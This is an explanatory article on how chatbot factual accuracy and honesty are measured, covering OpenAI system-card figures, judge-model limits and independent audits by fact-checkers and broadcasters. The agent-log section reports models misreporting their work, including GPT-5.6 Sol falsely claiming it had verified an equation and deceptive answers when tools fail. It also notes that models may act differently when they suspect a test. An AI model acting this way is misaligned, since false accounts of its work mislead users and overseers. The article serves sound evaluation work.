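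Part of the gap probably comes from errors clustering in the same answers. A chatbot that relies on a bad web page may make several mistakes in one answer and none in the next, so fewer answers are affected. But clustering is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Responses contain about 0.34 errors on average, so fitting every error into 4.8 percent of responses would require about seven in each, which is nearly every claim in an answer of average length. The judge must therefore have classed many errors as minor, and the 4.8 percent depends on which errors it counted as major. In the earlier reply about Edmund Hillary, one grader might call the wrong nationality major and the wrong place of death minor, while another might call both major.

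OpenAI also asked people to check claims that the judge had extracted, and they agreed with the judge 75 percent of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the judge tended to spot more real errors than the people did. As with SAFE, this check can't reveal errors that both sides missed, and the people never saw claims that the judge had failed to extract. With an error rate this low, even small lapses by the judge matter a lot. If one in twenty of the claims it accepted were false, the real error rate for gpt-5-thinking would be about 9 percent, twice the published figure.

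The comparison between models is more reliable, as long as the judge treated them alike. gpt-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 65 percent lower than o3's. Its responses contained almost as many correct claims, so it didn't lower the rate by saying much less.

The size of the measured improvement depends on the test. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40 percent of questions wrongly and o3 46 percent, a relative reduction of 13 percent. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, a reduction of more than 80 percent. All of these results come from the same report. The result from ordinary conversations is the most relevant to users, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

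### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results from a test on harder material, ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details and checks whether a new model's answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated reported errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason.

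OpenAI warns readers not to treat these results as error rates in ordinary use. Users flagged the conversations because something had gone wrong in them, so an estimate of ChatGPT's overall error rate based on them would be too high.

The results also aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, because the tests differ in what they count as well as in how the conversations were chosen. The 2025 test counted incorrect claims and responses with a major error, whereas the new one counts responses with any error. By the calculation above, that change alone could raise the figure from 4.8 percent to about 29 percent for the same answers.

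Flagged conversations also leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the most convincing errors are probably the rarest in the test. A user may spot a wrong answer about a country's capital at once, while a patient who gets a plausible but wrong dose may never report it.

Newer models may also have an advantage on tests built from older models' flagged errors. Suppose an old and a new model are each wrong in one conversation in ten, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up of the conversations the old model got wrong, the old model would fail every one if it repeated its answers, while the new model would fail about a tenth. The new model would then appear to have a tenth of the old model's error rate, though the two are equally accurate. In practice the effect is smaller, because models share many weaknesses and an old model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. It also depends on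 which models made the flagged errors.

Such a test is still useful because it shows whether known mistakes have gone away and needs fewer conversations to find a difference between models. Among 1,000 ordinary responses, models with major-error rates of 4.8 percent and 4 percent would make major errors in about 48 and 40 responses, a gap that chance could easily produce.

OpenAI still samples ordinary conversations, but to look for misconduct. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it randomly sampled past text conversations between GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data. It replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and a judge labelled the results. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent the work it had completed about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5, and conceal uncertainty 10 percent less often. It apparently also predicted more fabricated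 facts, but OpenAI did not consider this a high risk because the overall rate was very low and its judge was less precise in that category.

The judge relies on the model's written reasoning, so it probably wouldn't count an honest mistake. These results are therefore evidence about honesty more than truthfulness. The predictions are also rough. The rates in OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.5 typically differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.5. Comparing one simulation with another, as OpenAI did, should cancel some of this error. But OpenAI tested several categories without adjusting for the number of tests, so the 10 percent change could be due to chance.

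### Checking an agent's report against its log

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or running programs. Software can log each action, which makes many of the agent's statements about its own work unusually easy to check. If an agent reports that it ran 40 tests and all passed, a checker can look in the log to see whether it ran them and what the results were, without searching the web or deciding which source to trust.

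Logs are less conclusive for checking an agent's claims about what its actions achieved. In one case inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When challenged, the model found that its script had been given the expected answer, and that the integral the script was meant to calculate had never produced that answer. A log showing that the script had run and printed the right number would have seemed to confirm the false claim, so someone had to look at the code to find the problem.

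Testers usually measure this kind of honesty by giving an agent a task it can't complete and checking whether it admits this. OpenAI did so for GPT-5 in 2025, after older models had invented information when their tools failed:

| Test in 2025 | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent can't remove: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
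| Questions about an image that isn't there: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable questions: unanswerable questions recognised | 44% | 53% |

The first three rows show much larger improvements than the last. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with the same kinds of obstacle as those in the first three rows and rewarded it for admitting failure. The model clearly learned to admit failure in familiar situations, but the smaller gain on AbstentionBench suggests that this behavior carried over only partly to other questions.

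OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra with a coding test that counts an agent's false reports about what it has done, which tools it can access, what it has checked and whether it is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra.

A simpler test gives the model a question that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool. The model fails if its final message doesn't say that it couldn't search. The test penalises an omission, which most claim-by-claim methods can't do. An answer written from memory could be true in every detail and still fail, because the reader would assume the model had searched.

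In the main results for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. In a later appendix, the failure rates are 77.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6 percent for Astra, a ratio of almost 50. OpenAI had slightly revised the test in between, which may explain the difference. Small changes in a rate close to zero also change the ratio a lot. If Astra had failed 7.8 percent of the tasks, the ratio would have been ten, but the practical conclusion would have been much the same.

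The figures for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking (11 percent in 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (77.8 percent in 2026) come from different tasks and different rules for what counts as a failure, so they don't show that OpenAI's models became less honest. Only a test of both models on the same tasks could show whether honesty had declined.

The 2026 rates also don't describe what users see. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products. Those choices probably raise the failure rates. Models may also behave better than usual when they recognise a test, which would lower the rates. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 0.75 percent in the original work.

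### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic and Google have published results that are easier to compare across companies because they come from shared tests. On one of these tests, SimpleQA Verified, Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly the same. Both companies have since released newer models.

These scores aren't error rates for ordinary conversations. They also can't be compared with OpenAI's results on flagged conversations or missing search tools, because those comparisons included no Claude or Gemini models. The companies' reports show that each company's models have improved on some tests, but not whose chatbot states fewer falsehoods in everyday use.

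Shared tests can also be created by a company with a stake in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the FACTS tests and that its own model ranked first. The article also credits Google with several safeguards. Some questions are private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers, and other companies can submit their models. These steps reduce the risk of cheating, but Google still decided which abilities to test.

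### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing whether chatbots' answers change from day to day, which a single round of questions can't measure. Its team put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, according to its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. For this first report, the team graded several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

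The graders used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
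- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

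A one-time check of separate claims could easily miss all of these problems. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Cardiff that most working-age adults have to pay for NHS prescriptions. A judge model that finds an official page for England may accept the claim, although prescriptions are free in Wales. The answer is wrong for this user, but the judge model can't detect the error if the extracted claim doesn't mention Wales.

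Answers that go out of date cause a similar difficulty. If a benefit goes up on 1 April, an answer that was right on 31 March is wrong the next day. A chatbot tested only in March would get full marks. Asking it the same question every day shows how long it takes to give the new amount, provided the graders update their reference answers on time.

Repeating a test makes inconsistent answers easier to detect. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a single test has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. With daily tests over 70 days, the chance of never seeing a wrong answer is 0.9^70, or less than one in a thousand. Repetition also distinguishes a chatbot that always fails the same tenth of the questions from one that fails a different tenth each day, though both would get the same score on a single test. A user could discover the second chatbot's errors, but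 not the first's, by asking again.

Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions come to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects. A chatbot that reliably answered 20 of the questions correctly would score 91 percent. Even if the questions were a random sample of what people ask, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Full Fact picked questions of public importance, so its results are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of an overall error rate.

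An earlier trial by the same charity shows how much the choice of questions matters. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles about the same claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* counts dozens of major errors in that trial. The October report is more favourable, but this need not mean that chatbots improved in two months, because new rumours are harder to check than established rules.

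### Other tests from outside

Several larger outside studies have focused on news and politics, where errors may affect many people at once. Most report more errors than one would expect from OpenAI's 2025 figures.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or a misattributed statement, in about 30 percent of responses. Its AI judges agreed with a consensus of experts 86 percent of the time. The 30 percent error rate is far higher than OpenAI's 4.8 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which counts only major errors, but close to the 29 percent calculated above for responses with any error. That match is a coincidence, since the models and questions were different, but it shows that figures as far apart as 30 and 4.8 percent can be compatible.

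Some questions expose weaknesses that rarely show up in average scores. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit in which six commercial chatbots answered questions about news from six regional BBC services. Five of the services publish in languages other than English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. An English page can give a figure that is older than the one in the local report or differs from it, so a chatbot may quote its source correctly and still get the answer wrong.

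*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, apparently a summary of the same audit, reports that every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3 percent correct. About 39 percent of errors arose because the chatbot failed to retrieve what it needed, and another 33 percent because it found a page on the right subject with details that didn't answer the question. The paper also reports that GPT-5 scored only 19 percent on questions containing a false premise, compared with 70 percent for Grok 4. Random guessing among six options would have scored about 17 percent. GPT-5 could still have a low error rate in ordinary conversations if few users ask such questions.

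The largest of these studies, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), is based on 151,872 answers from seven AI products before the US midterm elections. It used questions that voters commonly ask and covered 63 close races. Accuracy differed substantially between products and between English and Spanish. With so many answers, chance is unlikely to explain large differences, but the results apply only to election questions.

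People did the grading in two other studies. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers about news. They found the assistants routinely misrepresented news content in every language and country tested. Journalists are well qualified to judge this, though their employers compete with chatbots for an audience.

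The British consumer organisation Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 questions about personal finance, chosen from search trends. Researchers scored each answer out of 20 for accuracy and for each of four other qualities. An answer with no points for accuracy could in principle still score 80 out of 100, so judging truthfulness requires the separate accuracy scores.

### What developers can see and outsiders can check

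Developers and outsiders have nearly opposite strengths:

| Measurement | Sample | Judge | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | Prompts representative of real conversations | Language model with web access, 75% agreement with people | Error rates |
| OpenAI, flagged conversations, 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported an error | Checks for any error and for the reported one | Comparisons between models, without private conversations |
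| Full Fact, 2026 | 22 questions chosen by fact-checkers, repeated daily | Fact-checkers working by hand | Questions, model answers written by its staff, and full analysis |
| Forum AI | News and political questions | AI judges, 86% agreement with experts | Results and methodology |

A developer can sample from millions of real conversations, test a model before its release and inspect its reasoning. But readers have to trust the developer's choice of test, and OpenAI changed its test between 2025 and 2026, so readers can't track a single measure over time. Outsiders can publish their questions and let anyone dispute a verdict, but they can't tell how often real users ask similar questions, so they can't convert their results into an overall error rate.

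Outsiders also need to test the product that people use. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing switched on by default, while many requests through its programming interface don't use browsing. A researcher who uses that interface to send thousands of questions conveniently may therefore be testing a less accurate system than the public chatbot. Which? avoided this problem by using the free consumer versions, but this meant running a much smaller test.

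An independent auditor with access to a company's systems could combine the two approaches. The auditor could draw a random sample of conversations, give successive models the same test, and publish the grading rules and error rates without revealing what users wrote. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI recently told the BBC that there was broad agreement on the need for such auditors, and that they shouldn't be embedded in the companies.
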